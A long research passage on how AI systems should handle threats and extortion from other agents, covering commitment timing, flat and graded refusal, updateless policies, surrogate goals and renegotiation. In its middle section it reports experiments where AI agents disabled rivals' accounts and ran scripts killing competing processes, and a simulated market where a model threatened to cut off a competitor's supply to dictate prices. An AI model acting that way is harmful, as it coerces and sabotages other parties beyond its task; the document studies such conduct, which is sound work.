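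The exception for old threats would also be difficult to use. If an AI gives in only to threats that are older than its design, a rival who commits tomorrow has a reason to claim that it committed years ago. Causal developers can take this lie into account because it would be an effect of their choice. If the AI could not check dates, the developers would have to choose one response to all threats. In the 100-unit case, they would choose to refuse every threat if more than 60% of rivals had forecasts that depended on the developers' choice. The same argument could lead an AI that repairs itself to refuse every threat, but it is weaker because fewer forecasts depend on a choice made so late.

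Cohen raised a related objection to Yudkowsky's claim that an LDT rival could exploit any successor that a CDT agent built. He asked whether the rival would also leave only one cent of the $10 to an LDT agent built by humans, if its creator had an ancestor who reasoned causally. If descent is what counts, a single causal reasoner in human history is enough to leave every AI open to exploitation, and early installation is too late, just as self-repair is.

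Descent from a causal reasoner is unlikely to matter by itself. The rival Yudkowsky describes profits only because the CDT agent foresees the rival's stubbornness and designs a successor to accommodate it. A distant ancestor who reasoned causally didn't design anything around such a forecast, so a rival gains nothing by treating the AI differently because of that ancestor.

A causal reasoner who designs the AI with that rival in mind is more exposed. If she expects the rival to be stubborn whatever she builds, she will build an AI that pays instead of one that follows LDT and holds out for a fair split. If she builds the LDT agent anyway, it will not pay, and the stubborn rival loses the $5 it could have had. So a CDT human can build an LDT agent that resists the rival, but her forecast may lead her not to.

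Developers can escape this if their reason for installing the disposition does not depend on how they expect rivals to respond. They might follow LDT themselves or object to rewarding extortion. Kokotajlo recalls a board game in which a friend announced a commitment to make him lose if he made a certain move. He refused to comply, and he suspects most people would call the gambit unsportsmanlike or even bullying. Someone who refuses because a threat feels like bullying does not first work out when the threatener committed.

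Such motives have to be genuine, though. Developers who adopt a principle against extortion because they calculate that it benefits them will be tempted to drop it when a forecast suggests that it doesn't. Companies also change managers, and a later manager who reasons causally could order engineers to remove the disposition. But developers who follow the principle regardless of any forecast will also ignore good evidence that most rivals are blind. LDT developers would consider that evidence, because a blind rival commits without predicting their reasoning.

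Non-causal grounds therefore close the gap in principle, but they add protection only against rivals who accurately predicted the developers' choice before the developers made it. Few people could do that today. For more ordinary rivals, developers who reason causally already have sufficient reason to act early.

### Whether the first encounters have already happened

In December 2025, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had AI agents trade its employees' belongings for a week. Anthropic's *Project Deal*, published in April 2026, describes the trial. Claude interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to buy and sell and how they wanted their agents to bargain. Each agent had $100 to spend. The agents then listed items, haggled and closed deals on the company's messaging system without consulting the employees. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees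 exchanged the goods.

Anthropic also ran three other versions of the market that did not lead to real exchanges. In two of the four versions, each person's agent was equally likely to be Claude Opus 4.5 or the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus earned $2.68 more on average as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, in a market where the median price was $12. Opus sold one employee's broken bicycle for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38. Participants rated the fairness of the two models' deals almost identically, so those with the weaker agent did not seem to notice their disadvantage.

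Instructions to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on whether an item sold, or on its price once Anthropic controlled for the higher asking prices of sellers who gave such instructions. In a sequel, *Project Swap* (2026), agents traded books. Anthropic re-ran those markets dozens of times and again found that the choice of model affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did. These results give some reason to doubt that developers could install a disposition on the day of release by adding a paragraph to the prompt, but only a weak one, because haggling over a bicycle is very different from refusing a threat.

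These were strategic encounters in the ordinary sense, since the best offer for one agent depended on what another would accept. But an agent could only list goods, make offers and close deals. None of those moves could destroy what another agent held, so a seller who turned down an offer still had the item. Anthropic also says it did not make the market especially adversarial, and the participants were colleagues who had volunteered. Project Deal is good evidence that AI agents can bargain over real goods and that a weaker agent costs its owner money, but it is not evidence about how agents respond to committed threats.

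Other tests came closer to conflict. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), three copies of one model each had to convert the same program into a different programming language, initially without knowing about the others. Anthropic based the test on behaviour it had observed in real use. The agents disabled each other's accounts and wrote scripts that kept killing competing processes. Such a script resembles a commitment because it keeps doing damage without further decisions, but the agent that wrote it can still switch it off. With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, while most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled.

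According to the law firm Nelson Mullins (2026), an early version of Claude Mythos in a simulated market turned a competitor into a dependent wholesale customer, then threatened to cut off the competitor's supply in order to dictate prices. This would be a committed threat only if the model could not back down after the competitor refused.

The deadlines may depend more on what outsiders can already learn about these systems than on whether anyone has threatened them. Anthropic found that agents running on the same model often behave alike. When 30 of them started building a game together, 18 gave their branch of the code exactly the same name. Anthropic expects more variety in real use, where agents have different backgrounds. But a rival who can rent a model can threaten it many times and record how often it concedes. Against such rivals, the deadline has passed for any model already on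 sale.

A successor with different training might respond differently, but rivals who know the older model will probably expect the same behavior at first. Developers who plan to make their next model refuse to give in to threats therefore have to show rivals that it differs before those rivals commit to threats based on the older model's record.

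## Refusal rules and updateless policies

Developers who act in time still have to choose which policy to install. They could have the AI refuse every threat (flat refusal), or let it give in occasionally, but too rarely to make threats worthwhile (graded refusal). Or they could write no rule about threats and give the AI a general updateless policy, which refuses only where its prior implies that refusing deters threats. All three options assume that the AI can tell a threat from an honest offer, which is itself a hard problem.

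### Flat refusal

An AI that uses flat refusal never gives in to a threat, whatever the size of the demand or the threatened harm. In the 100-unit threat case, the AI keeps everything if the threatener foresees the refusal, and ends with 0 if the threatener commits to the threat anyway.

The rule requires no knowledge of the counterpart's payoffs. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined an armed robber who threatens to kill a man's children unless he opens his safe. The man swallows a drug that makes him briefly irrational and tells the robber to go ahead. Neither threats nor torture can now get the safe open, so the robber can only flee. The man doesn't need to know how badly the robber wants the gold. Similarly, an AI with flat refusal deters anyone who foresees the refusal and would lose even slightly by carrying out the threat. (The drug would not have helped against a robber who had already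 bound himself to kill.)

Flat refusal does worse when the two sides sincerely disagree about what is fair. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Ultimatum Game*, considers a responder who thinks her fair share of $10 is $5. If she rejects every lower offer, and the proposer sincerely believes her fair share is $4.99 and offers that, both get nothing. But if she accepts every lower offer, a proposer who predicts this will offer her less than $5.

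### Graded refusal

Yudkowsky suggests that the responder accept any offer of $5 or more, and reject lower offers just often enough that the proposer gains nothing by making them. Suppose the proposer offers an amount q below $5, which would leave it with 10 − q. If the responder accepts with probability

5 / (10 − q),

the proposer averages exactly $5, the same as from a fair offer. She therefore accepts slightly less often than that. An offer of $4 would leave the proposer $6, so she accepts it with a probability just below 5/6. An offer of $1 would leave the proposer $9, so she accepts it with a probability just below 5/9. Yudkowsky's formula raises the fraction to the power 1.01, which makes the proposer's average fall gently as its offers get lower.

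| Offer | Acceptance under the formula | Proposer's average | Acceptance by people | Proposer's average against people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 100% | $5.00 | 96% | $4.80 |
| $4 | 83.2% | $4.99 | 79% | $4.74 |
| $3 | 71.2% | $4.98 | 45% | $3.15 |
| $2 | 62.2% | $4.98 | 27% | $2.16 |
| $1 | 55.2% | $4.97 | 20% | $1.80 |

The figures for people come from one laboratory experiment. People reject low offers much more often than the formula requires, and Yudkowsky thinks this may make sense if some responders are "doves", who give in too easily. Suppose ordinary responders accept $3 70% of the time and doves accept it 90% of the time. The proposer then makes an average of $4.90 from ordinary responders and $6.30 from doves. If it cannot tell them apart and more than 1 responder in 14 is a dove, it does better by offering $3 than $5. The other responders then have to refuse more often to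 offset the doves' acceptances.

Graded refusal wastes some of the money. A responder offered $4 of the $10 refuses about one time in six, and then neither player gets anything. Some waste seems unavoidable, because Stuart Armstrong had already proved that no bargaining solution can both avoid waste and give the parties no incentive to lie about their preferences.

The waste can also come from the terms of a deal instead of from random refusals. In 2013 Yudkowsky proposed that an agent accept less than its fair share only in deals that also leave the other side with less than its fair share. Suppose the agent thinks 12 points each is fair, its counterpart insists on 13 for itself and 11 for the agent, and both get 8 if they fail to agree. The agent refuses that split but can accept 10 for itself and 11 for the counterpart, who has then lost a point by insisting. *Cooperative Oracles* generalises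 this idea to games with several players, and gives each player a "fair set" of outcomes in which it does not consider itself exploited. No such deal exists in the 100-unit case, because the threatener's fair share is nothing and any payment gives it more.

Random refusal does carry over to threats. Let F be what the counterpart would get by behaving fairly, D what it gets if the AI concedes, and c what it loses if the AI refuses. If the AI concedes with probability p, pressing the demand is worth less to the counterpart than behaving fairly as long as

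p < (F + c) / (D + c).

For the $4 offer, F is 5, D is 6 and c is 0, which gives 5/6. In the 100-unit case, F is 0, D is 40 and c is 10, which gives the familiar 20%. An AI that concedes 19% of the time leaves the threatener with an average of

0.19 × 40 − 0.81 × 10 = −0.5,

so a threatener who knows the odds stays away, and the AI keeps its 100 units. Deterrence does not require complete inflexibility.

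In other games the AI can concede nearly every time. Suppose that in Chicken each driver loses 100 in a crash, and that if only one swerves, that driver loses 1 and the other gains 5. The drivers could instead toss a coin for who swerves, for an average gain of 2 each. The AI can swerve for a driver who has committed to going straight up to 102/105 of the time, or about 97%, before committing becomes more profitable than the coin toss. If it swerves 97% of the time, the committed driver averages 1.85. An AI that always refuses to concede would crash every time it met a driver who had committed anyway.

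Graded refusal helps less in the 100-unit case. Against a threatener who commits regardless, an AI that concedes 19% of the time averages 11.4 units, compared with 0 under flat refusal. Flat refusal stops being worthwhile when the share of such threateners reaches 40%, and conceding just under 20% of the time raises that threshold to about 45%.

The AI gets this benefit only if it knows the threatener's payoffs, and a mistake can greatly reduce its own payoff. If the threatener would really lose 1 instead of 10 by carrying out the threat, an AI that concedes 19% of the time gives it an average gain of almost 7. The threatener therefore commits, and the AI averages 11.4 instead of keeping 100. Graded refusal also gives threateners a reason to exaggerate how much they would lose by carrying out the threat, whereas they usually want a target to believe they would lose little. A threatener who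 would really lose 10 but convinces the AI that it would lose 40 gets the AI to concede 49% of the time, and gains 14.5 on average.

The AI must also concede less often as the demand grows. If it conceded to every demand 19% of the time, it would deter a demand for 40 units but not one for 60, which would still earn the threatener 3.3 units on average. Its choices must also be unpredictable. The researcher in Counterfactual Blackmail predicts the AI perfectly. If that includes its random numbers, the researcher will threaten only when the AI is going to concede. The AI can avoid this by drawing its random numbers from a physical source, such as a quantum process, after the threatener has committed.

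The margin is even narrower if a threatener cannot tell this AI from doves, which always concede. A concession rate of 19% then stops deterring threats once more than about 1 AI in 80 is a dove.

All these considerations favour conceding less often. An AI that concedes 2% of the time still deters threats if the threatener's cost is only 1, or if 18% of similar AIs are doves, but not if both are true. Against a threatener who commits regardless, it does about 10 units worse than an AI that concedes 19% of the time. Developers would therefore probably want near-total refusal for outright extortion. Graded refusal is much more valuable in disputes over how to share a gain, where each side has some claim and a rigid AI would lose many deals it could safely have accepted.

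### Updateless policies

An AI with an updateless policy starts from a prior, which assigns a probability P(w) to each possible world w. It considers every policy π, meaning every rule that assigns an act to each thing it might observe, and picks the one with the highest value of

Σ P(w) × U(π, w),

where U(π, w) is how well the policy turns out in that world. It then does whatever the policy prescribes for what it actually observes.

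Martín Soto illustrates this in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024) with a bet called Counterfactual Mugging. A predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, the predictor pays the agent $1,000, provided it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth $450 on average. Once the coin has landed heads, paying only loses $100, but an updateless agent still pays.

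In the 100-unit case, let d be the probability, according to the AI's prior, that refusing would deter the threatener. If the AI could only refuse flatly or concede, it would refuse when d is above 60%. But it can also consider random policies. Conceding just under 20% of the time is worth almost

100d + 12(1 − d),

which is better than always conceding once d is above about 55%. It is also better than flat refusal unless the AI is practically certain that refusal deters. An updateless AI that knew the threatener's payoffs could therefore arrive at graded refusal without anyone having programmed the rule. With a lower d it would simply concede, so developers who install an updateless policy have not guaranteed that the AI resists threats.

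The policy can also refuse threateners who predicted its response and concede to those who committed blindly, since refusing a blind threatener loses 60 units more than conceding and deters nothing. But this gives other threateners a reason to commit blindly too. Suppose 10% of rivals would commit blindly in any case. Conceding to them gains 6 units on average across all rivals, but loses 40 for each other rival who commits blindly in response. The exception is worthwhile only if fewer than one in six of the others would do so. To judge this, the AI has to know how rivals would respond to its policy, which is much more than it needs to know for flat or graded refusal.

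### What a decision procedure updates on

Soto also formally defines what it means to update on a piece of information. A decision procedure updates on information if the information is upstream of its decisions in the computation, or equivalently, if some decision would have been different had the information been different. An agent can therefore know something without updating on it. For example, an AI may know that a threatener has committed, but it updates on that fact only if it would have answered an uncommitted threatener differently.

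An updateless commitment binds an agent not to update on some set of the things it might later learn. This set can range from empty, which leaves the agent free to respond to everything it learns, to complete, in which case nothing it learns can change what it does.

Suppose that in the 100-unit case S contains three facts:

- k: whether the threatener has committed
- m: how much it demands and what carrying out the threat would cost it
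- f: whether it predicted the AI's response

There are then eight possible commitments. An agent that ignores only k is more responsive than one that ignores both k and m, but Soto's ordering does not rank an agent that ignores only k against one that ignores only f.

Flat refusal ignores all three facts. Graded refusal uses only m, which sets the probability of refusal. If a policy refuses only the rivals who predicted it, it uses f but ignores k. A causal reasoner responds to k, and this makes committing profitable.

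Real agents cannot simply choose from such a list, because they do not know everything S contains and can adopt only commitments that a finite program can describe. They may also be unsure what a given program will do with facts they have never considered. Studying the program would help, but it can also reveal information the agent would have preferred to ignore. At each step, the agent has to choose between thinking a little more and committing based on what it knows. In a discussion of the formalism, a commenter suggested that an agent could also ignore a fact with some fixed probability. Soto agreed that the framework could include this, but he doubts that refining the framework further would tell anyone which commitments to make.

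In a comment on Soto's essay, Yudkowsky objected that an updateless agent never needs to stay ignorant, because it responds to each new fact as its earlier self would have wanted. Soto agreed, but replied that the earlier self still has to decide which facts should affect which actions, and that no rule for deciding this is right for every set of beliefs. The agent also can't learn everything first and then choose what to use, because that choice would depend on everything it had learned.

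### The prior and the thinking time

The prior is therefore one free parameter of an updateless policy. Suppose that refusal would deter 90% of threateners. An AI whose prior puts the figure at 80% refuses and gets 90 on average, but an AI whose prior puts it at 50% concedes and gets 60. Threateners who learn of the second AI's pessimism will commit to their threats, although most would have backed down if it refused. The AI may never learn of its mistake from experience, because if it always concedes, it does not find out who would have backed down. Two updateless agents with different priors can also clash. *Open-minded updatelessness* describes agents that revise their prior when they discover possibilities they had not conceived of.

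The other free parameter is how long the AI thinks before it fixes its policy, which matters because an AI can learn about a threatener by calculation as well as by observation. Soto replaces the coin in Counterfactual Mugging with a mathematical fact, such as whether the trillionth digit of π is even. An agent that has not worked out the digit would want to commit to paying, just as it would before a coin toss. If it works out the digit first and lets the answer affect its choice, it loses the benefit of that commitment. But it may need the digit for something else, and it usually cannot tell in advance where knowing something will help and where it will hurt.

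The mathematician Scott Garrabrant proposed that a version of the agent with very little computing power should choose the policy, which is a program to run once the agent has more resources. The later agent can discover harder facts and respond to them, but only as the limited agent laid down. Garrabrant argues that this policy is the limited agent's "son", in the sense of Son-of-CDT. An agent that can rewrite itself, and whose computing power grows, therefore becomes updateless about whatever it had not worked out when it rewrote itself. He notes that someone still has to choose the limited agent's decision theory. If it is CDT, the result is Son-of-CDT, which gives in to old threats.

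Garrabrant found "son of" agents (those that other agents would choose to become) unsatisfying to think about, partly because it is hard to foresee what they will do. One commenter asked why this should worry developers, since if they trust an agent's decisions, they should trust its decision about what to become, and if they don't, they are in trouble anyway. The argument is reasonable, but an updateless policy requires developers to trust the agent when it knows least.

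Wei Dai replied that he had made a similar proposal in 2011, called UDT2, and that it left the problem of how long the AI should think in the first stage. If that stage is too short, its probabilities for logical facts may be very noisy, and the AI could make a terrible decision. If it is too long, the AI may take account of too many logical facts and lose in bargaining with agents that reason about each other from afar.

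The 100-unit case shows the dangers of thinking for too short or too long a time before choosing a policy. Suppose refusal would deter 80% of threateners. An AI that stops thinking very early may estimate 50%, decide to concede, and get 60 instead of an expected 80. An AI that thinks for very long may deduce that this particular threatener has already committed. If it treats that commitment as fixed when it chooses its policy, it will see no benefit in refusing and will concede. A threatener who foresees this will commit, and the AI will again get 60. Ideally, the AI would stop thinking after it understood how threateners generally behave but before it worked out what this one had done.

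Dai saw an arms race between developers, in which each has an incentive to give its AI less initial thinking time than would otherwise be best. The AI can then commit sooner, so that it avoids taking other AIs' commitments into account while they might still take account of its own. Dai wanted to avoid this race but did not know how.

One reply suggested making the thinking time an adjustable parameter, the stage at which to stop a logical inductor. A logical inductor is an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements using a kind of betting market, whose prices improve the longer it runs. The aim was to prove that the AI does well on sufficiently distant problems if the parameter is high enough. The reply admitted that this would not solve the problem, though it might show what a solution would achieve. Demski (2017), in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, asked whether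 there is a principled way to avoid the market's early chaos without learning things the agent ought to ignore.

A commenter on Soto's essay proposed a simpler setting, in which the agent updates on everything it calculates but not on what it observes, so it never has a reason to avoid thinking clearly. Soto answered that the line between calculation and observation is not sharp, and that other agents may still exploit those that update on their calculations. In the 100-unit case, this agent would ignore a commitment it learned about from a message but could concede to one it deduced from the threatener's code. Threateners would then have a reason to publish their code so that the agent could deduce their commitments.

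Demski later became more pessimistic. In *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection*, he concluded that updateless decision theory offers no conceptual tools for coordination between several agents. He suggested that this is related to its difficulty handling uncertainty about logical facts.

Developers who install a refusal rule do not have to decide how long the AI should think about the threats that the rule covers. In Garrabrant's terms, the developers are the limited agent, and the rule is the program they want the AI to run when it knows more than they do. They are in little danger of deducing what a future rival has committed to, but their prior may well be poor because they have to guess which rivals the AI will meet and how many a refusal would deter.

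## Surrogate goals and renegotiation

Even a well-chosen refusal rule will sometimes fail. A threatener may misjudge the AI, or commit regardless of its policy, and then carry out the threat. In the 100-unit threat case, the AI would lose everything. Another approach is to try to make carried-out threats less harmful without changing how willing the AI is to concede.

According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed surrogate goals in unpublished work in 2016. Tobias Baumann published the first account in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* (2017). In his example, Alice changes her preferences so that she dreads the creation of a certain platinum sphere. Bob then threatens to make the sphere instead of threatening something she had always valued. If she refuses and he makes it, nothing she originally cared about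 is harmed. Baumann acknowledged that Alice might still give Bob what he wants, so she can still lose resources to extortion. The method can, however, be combined with any other defence against extortion.

### Threats against something harmless

DiGiovanni gives exact definitions in the April 2026 agenda. Suppose each party bargains by a program, a rule that determines what it does given what the others have committed to. A safe Pareto improvement (SPI) is a transformation f of these programs such that, for every combination of programs p in some set P, all parties do at least as well under f(p) as under p. It is called "safe" because this holds for every combination in P, so the parties can know that none of them will lose by the change without predicting how they would have bargained or agreeing on a fair division.

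For example, *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* (Macé et al.) describes two parties who would otherwise fight over a territory. They could instead hold a lottery in which each party's chance of getting the territory equals its chance of winning the war. Each would expect as much territory as it would from fighting, and both would avoid the damage of a war.

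In a surrogate threat, the threatener claims it will bring about some outcome unless the target concedes. The outcome would leave the threatener worse off but would not harm the target's original goal, so normally the target doesn't care and the threat is useless. A surrogate goal is a change to the target's preferences that makes it dislike the outcome for its own sake.

The target could also keep its preferences and change only how it responds to threats. DiGiovanni calls the target's policy α-concession-equivalent if, for any demand, the target is as likely to concede to a surrogate threat as to an equally credible threat against its original goal that would harm the threatener α times as much if carried out. If α is only slightly above 1, the policy is "concession-equivalent". The threatener then has a reason to choose the surrogate threat, because it is just as likely to win a concession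 and the threatener loses slightly less if the target refuses.

Suppose the AI in the 100-unit case concedes half the time. The threatener loses 10 by executing an ordinary threat and 9 by executing a surrogate threat, so α is 10/9, or about 1.11.

| Threat | Threatener's average | Average for the AI's original goal |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, costing 10 to execute | 0.5 × 40 − 0.5 × 10 = 15 | 0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 0 = 30 |
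| Surrogate, costing 9 to execute | 0.5 × 40 − 0.5 × 9 = 15.5 | 0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 100 = 80 |

The threatener prefers the surrogate threat by half a unit, and the AI's original goal gains 50. The AI still hands over 40 units as often as before. The whole gain comes from cases where it refuses and the threatener destroys something that never mattered to the original goal.

An AI that always concedes therefore gains nothing from the surrogate goal, because the threatener never has to carry out a threat and the AI ends with 60 under either one. If the AI concedes with probability p, and the threatener would have made a threat anyway, the surrogate is worth 100(1 − p) to the original goal. It is worth most to an AI that usually refuses but still faces committed threats.

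The discount can also attract threats that nobody would otherwise have made. A threatener who loses 9 instead of 10 profits from committing if the AI concedes more than 9/49 of the time, or about 18.4%. An AI that concedes 19% of the time deters ordinary threats but not threats against the surrogate, which earn the threatener about 0.3 on average. The AI then averages 92.4 instead of 100 on its original goal. If the threatener loses 9.9, the threshold rises to 19.8%, and conceding 19% of the time deters these threats too. Developers would therefore want the smallest discount that still attracts threateners to the surrogate.

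The payment can also rise when the threat becomes cheaper to carry out. *Surrogate goals and private information* (2019) models the payment with the Nash bargaining solution, which picks the deal that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over disagreement. If carrying out a fully credible threat would cost the target T and the threatener C, the payment is (T − C)/2. With T at 100, reducing C from 10 to 9 raises the payment from 45 to 45.5.

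To set the discount, the AI has to know how much the threatener would lose by carrying out each threat. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* identifies this as a main obstacle, because the threatener may keep those losses private. If the threatener would lose 11 by destroying the surrogate, it stays with the ordinary threat and the surrogate achieves nothing. If it would lose only 5, committing becomes profitable at a concession rate above about 11%, and an AI that concedes 15% of the time would start receiving threats.

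The threatener also has to believe that the surrogate goal is real. Center on Long-Term Risk's copy of Baumann's post considers a case where Bob thinks Alice is only pretending to have adopted one. He then threatens what she originally valued. She still values it and responds as she would have without the surrogate, so the surrogate fails but does no harm. Surrogate goals also don't help against a rival who commits without learning anything about the AI, because that rival won't know about the surrogate. They help against rivals who know what the AI cares about but misjudge its firmness or are too stubborn to respond to it.

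An AI that truly dislikes a harmless surrogate outcome may also use resources to prevent it. For example, someone as afraid of water guns as of real ones might campaign to ban water guns. A concession-equivalent policy avoids this problem because the AI responds to the surrogate outcome only when someone threatens to bring it about. But a rival may find this policy harder to trust, since the AI has no reason of its own to make concessions to prevent that outcome once the threat arrives.

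### Why the surrogate goal should come first

The calculation above kept the chance of concession fixed at 50%. An AI that expects threats to target a surrogate goal has an incentive to lower that chance. Whether it acts on this incentive may depend on when it acquires the surrogate goal.

Suppose half of all threateners commit whatever the AI's policy is, and the others commit only against an AI that concedes. The AI must choose between always conceding and always refusing. If it already has the surrogate goal, it counts the destruction of the surrogate as a loss of 100. By its own lights, refusing is worth

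0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 = 50,

while conceding is worth 60, so it concedes, as it would have without the surrogate. If it chooses its policy first and knows that it will acquire the surrogate goal later, it has no stake in the surrogate yet. Refusing then appears to be worth 100, because every executed threat will destroy something it doesn't care about. So it binds itself to refuse.

A stubborn threatener that threatens the surrogate loses 9, whereas an AI without a surrogate would have paid it 40. A threatener that understands this has good reason to ignore the surrogate and threaten the original goal. The AI has already bound itself to refuse, so it gets 0 from the stubborn half of threateners and 100 from the rest. It averages 50, less than the 60 it would have had if nobody had thought of surrogates.

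DiGiovanni therefore says that surrogate goals "arguably" work only if an agent adopts them before making any other bargaining commitments, and cites Oesterheld for the same ordering. A refusal rule is a bargaining commitment, so on this argument, developers who want both a surrogate goal and a firm refusal rule should install the surrogate goal first, then choose the refusal rule as though the surrogate mattered. Adding the surrogate to an AI that already refuses everything would not show rivals that its firmness is independent of the surrogate.

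The same worry applies to every SPI. Just as insured people may take more risks, agents that expect conflict to do little harm may demand more. A counterpart that foresees this will decline to participate unless it has some assurance that participating won't lead to higher demands. DiGiovanni offers two versions of that assurance.

An agent satisfies participation independence if its demands are the same as they would have been if its counterpart had not participated in the SPI. It satisfies foreknowledge independence if its demands are the same as they would have been if it had known, before setting them, that the counterpart wouldn't participate.

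In the agenda's example, an agent demands 60% of a pie whether or not its counterpart participates in the SPI, so it satisfies participation independence. But it would have demanded only 50% if it had known in advance that the counterpart would not participate, so it violates foreknowledge independence. It demands the extra 10% because it expects the SPI to soften any conflict. A counterpart who demands 50% and has never heard of SPIs ends up in a real conflict that the lower demand would have avoided.

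The argument for participation independence is that if the agent's demands don't respond to participation, the counterpart's bargaining position is no worse for having joined. DiGiovanni finds the argument for foreknowledge independence less clear, but notes that developers who add an SPI to their AI, and keep its demands the same as they would have been without one, won't have made conflict more likely with AIs that refuse to use SPIs. If counterparts insist on foreknowledge independence, the case for adopting surrogate goals first is stronger, because an agent with a stake in the surrogate has little reason to inflate its demands.

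### Renegotiation

Agents can also agree on a less destructive result after bargaining has failed, without giving anyone a new goal. A renegotiation program follows its original bargaining program in full if the counterpart doesn't use a renegotiation program. If the counterpart does use one, the renegotiation program still makes its original demands, but if these lead to conflict, it proposes one or more outcomes that are better for both sides than the conflict. If both sides propose the same outcome, the agents carry it out instead.

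DiGiovanni imagines two AIs negotiating over the values of a successor. The first demands a 50% share no matter what. The second demands 80%, and will trigger a doomsday device if the first refuses. The demands add up to 130%, so the device goes off. With renegotiation programs, the AIs make the same incompatible demands, but both then propose that each attempt a takeover without doomsday devices. One may lose badly, but both prefer that risk to the device going off. Because they have not softened their demands, they have not become easier to exploit.

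The two sides' proposals may not match. One side might accept only a lottery weighted by each side's chance of winning a war, while the other accepts only an even lottery. They would then have to bargain over how to avoid the consequences of failed bargaining. Researchers call this the safe Pareto improvement (SPI) selection problem.

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) addresses this by letting each agent propose a set of acceptable outcomes. From the outcomes in both sets, the agents choose an efficient one, meaning that neither agent could do better without the other doing worse. An agent can also make its set depend on how the other agent chooses its own.

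Each agent might worry that a generous set of fallback outcomes will invite aggression. So it adds only outcomes that leave the other agent no better off than if the other had conceded everything. Neither agent can then gain more by causing a conflict than by conceding. When both agents add such outcomes, their sets overlap, and each is sure to do at least as well as under its least preferred efficient outcome.

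Macé and colleagues illustrate this with two countries dividing a territory worth 100, where a war would cost each side 50. The worst efficient outcome for either country is that the other takes everything, which leaves it with 0. The guarantee therefore replaces −50 with at least 0 for both. It goes no further because some beliefs would make a country hold out for its own favourite fallback. Yudkowsky's 2013 proposal for unfair deals that cost both sides gives the same guarantee when everyone uses it. He did not prove that each agent would choose it individually, and the 2024 paper does so for its own procedure, under these conditions:

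- The agents commit independently, and each either believes that its choice is almost no evidence about the others' choices or ignores such evidence.
- Each can verify the others' programs, including how those programs would have responded to different ones.
- All of them know how much every outcome is worth to everyone.
- No agent expects the others to bargain harder because it has offered the extra fallback outcomes.
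- The rule for choosing from the shared set picks an efficient outcome, and adding options that are better for everyone never leaves anyone worse off.

Macé and colleagues consider the condition about punishment mild, because a counterpart who bargained harder in response would gain nothing by it. They also think the result would extend to agents who don't know one another's payoffs. The independence condition is harder to meet. An AI that reasons causally meets the condition about evidence, since it ignores what its own choice suggests about other agents' choices. But the threats that self-repair leaves in place come from rivals who committed first, and the proof does not cover cases where one agent moves before another. DiGiovanni reports unpublished work suggesting that the core argument holds without independent commitment, but wants to check this more carefully.

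In the 100-unit case, the guarantee would remove the main drawback of refusing. Suppose the efficient outcomes are those in which the AI pays between 0 and 40 units. The AI's least preferred of these leaves it with 60, and the threatener's least preferred leaves the threatener with 0. If the threatener has committed and the AI refuses, the fallback gives the AI at least 60 and the threatener at least 0, compared with 0 and −10 if the threat were executed. They could reach 60 and 0 by destroying 40 of the AI's units instead of executing the threat. Refusing would then never leave the AI worse off than conceding.

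But a fallback that protects the AI also protects the threatener. If the AI concedes 10% of the time, a threatener normally expects to lose 5 by committing, so it stays away. If the fallback removes the loss from a failed threat, the threatener expects to gain 4 and makes the threat. To prevent this, the AI must reserve the fallback for threateners who would have committed without it, which requires verifying what they would have done. DiGiovanni acknowledges that one algorithm in the 2024 paper has a related flaw, because it makes the offer unconditionally and so gives a counterpart little to lose by renegotiating more aggressively. According to the agenda, a conditional offer should fix this, though nobody has yet confirmed it formally.

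Surrogate goals might make verification easier. A rival may be able to check that an AI has a surrogate goal, and that its developers have given it full control of the negotiation, without working out what the AI would have demanded in a world without SPIs. DiGiovanni treats this as an open question. If it works, developers have another reason to hand over control without first fixing the AI's demands, because a rival would learn little from the AI's control of the negotiation if those demands were already fixed.

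### Whether agents would bargain as before

Vojtěch Kovařík, a game theorist, objects that SPIs rest on an unrealistic framing. In his view, they work fully as intended only if the parties otherwise act as though SPIs did not exist. He imagines a fairy who arrives unexpectedly after everyone has sent their negotiators and offers a contract that replaces the worst outcomes with milder ones. Nobody could have planned for her offer. In reality, people who know about SPIs can choose more aggressive negotiators long before any particular dispute.

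In his example, a merchant's caravan passes through bandit country. If the bandits leave it alone, the caravan earns 9 and they earn 0. An armed ambush leaves each side with 3 if the caravan gives in and −2 if it resists. In an SPI, the bandits could attack unarmed and the caravan could respond as if they had weapons. Each side would then get 4 if the caravan gave in, but if it resisted, the caravan would get 9 and the bandits −1.

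| Merchant's instruction | Armed ambush: caravan, bandits | Unarmed ambush: caravan, bandits |
|---|---|---|
| Give in | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |
| Resist | −2, −2 | 9, −1 |

Whatever the merchant has told the caravan to do, the bandits do better unarmed. The merchant foresees this and tells the caravan to resist, which gets the merchant 9 instead of 4. The bandits end up with −1, whereas they would have had 3 without the SPI. If the bandits can commit first, they keep their weapons and the caravan has to give in.

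Kovařík argues that this can happen without anyone planning it. If many merchants send out caravans with varying instructions and imitate whichever earn the most, resistance will spread as unarmed ambushes become common. But the merchant can be worse off when the party making demands loses out. In one variant, the bandits are rangers who keep monsters out of the forest. They leave because the work no longer pays, and the merchant gives up the route and ends with a payoff of 0 instead of 3.

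A commenter replied that Kovařík's caravan had made the wrong commitment. It had promised to treat unarmed and armed ambushes alike, which it can do by resisting both. It should instead have promised to work out the right response for a world where every ambush is armed, and to respond that way even to unarmed bandits. The bandits should disarm only for a caravan that makes this stronger promise. A caravan known for keeping it would have an advantage over its competitors, because bandits would threaten it with toy guns instead of real ones.

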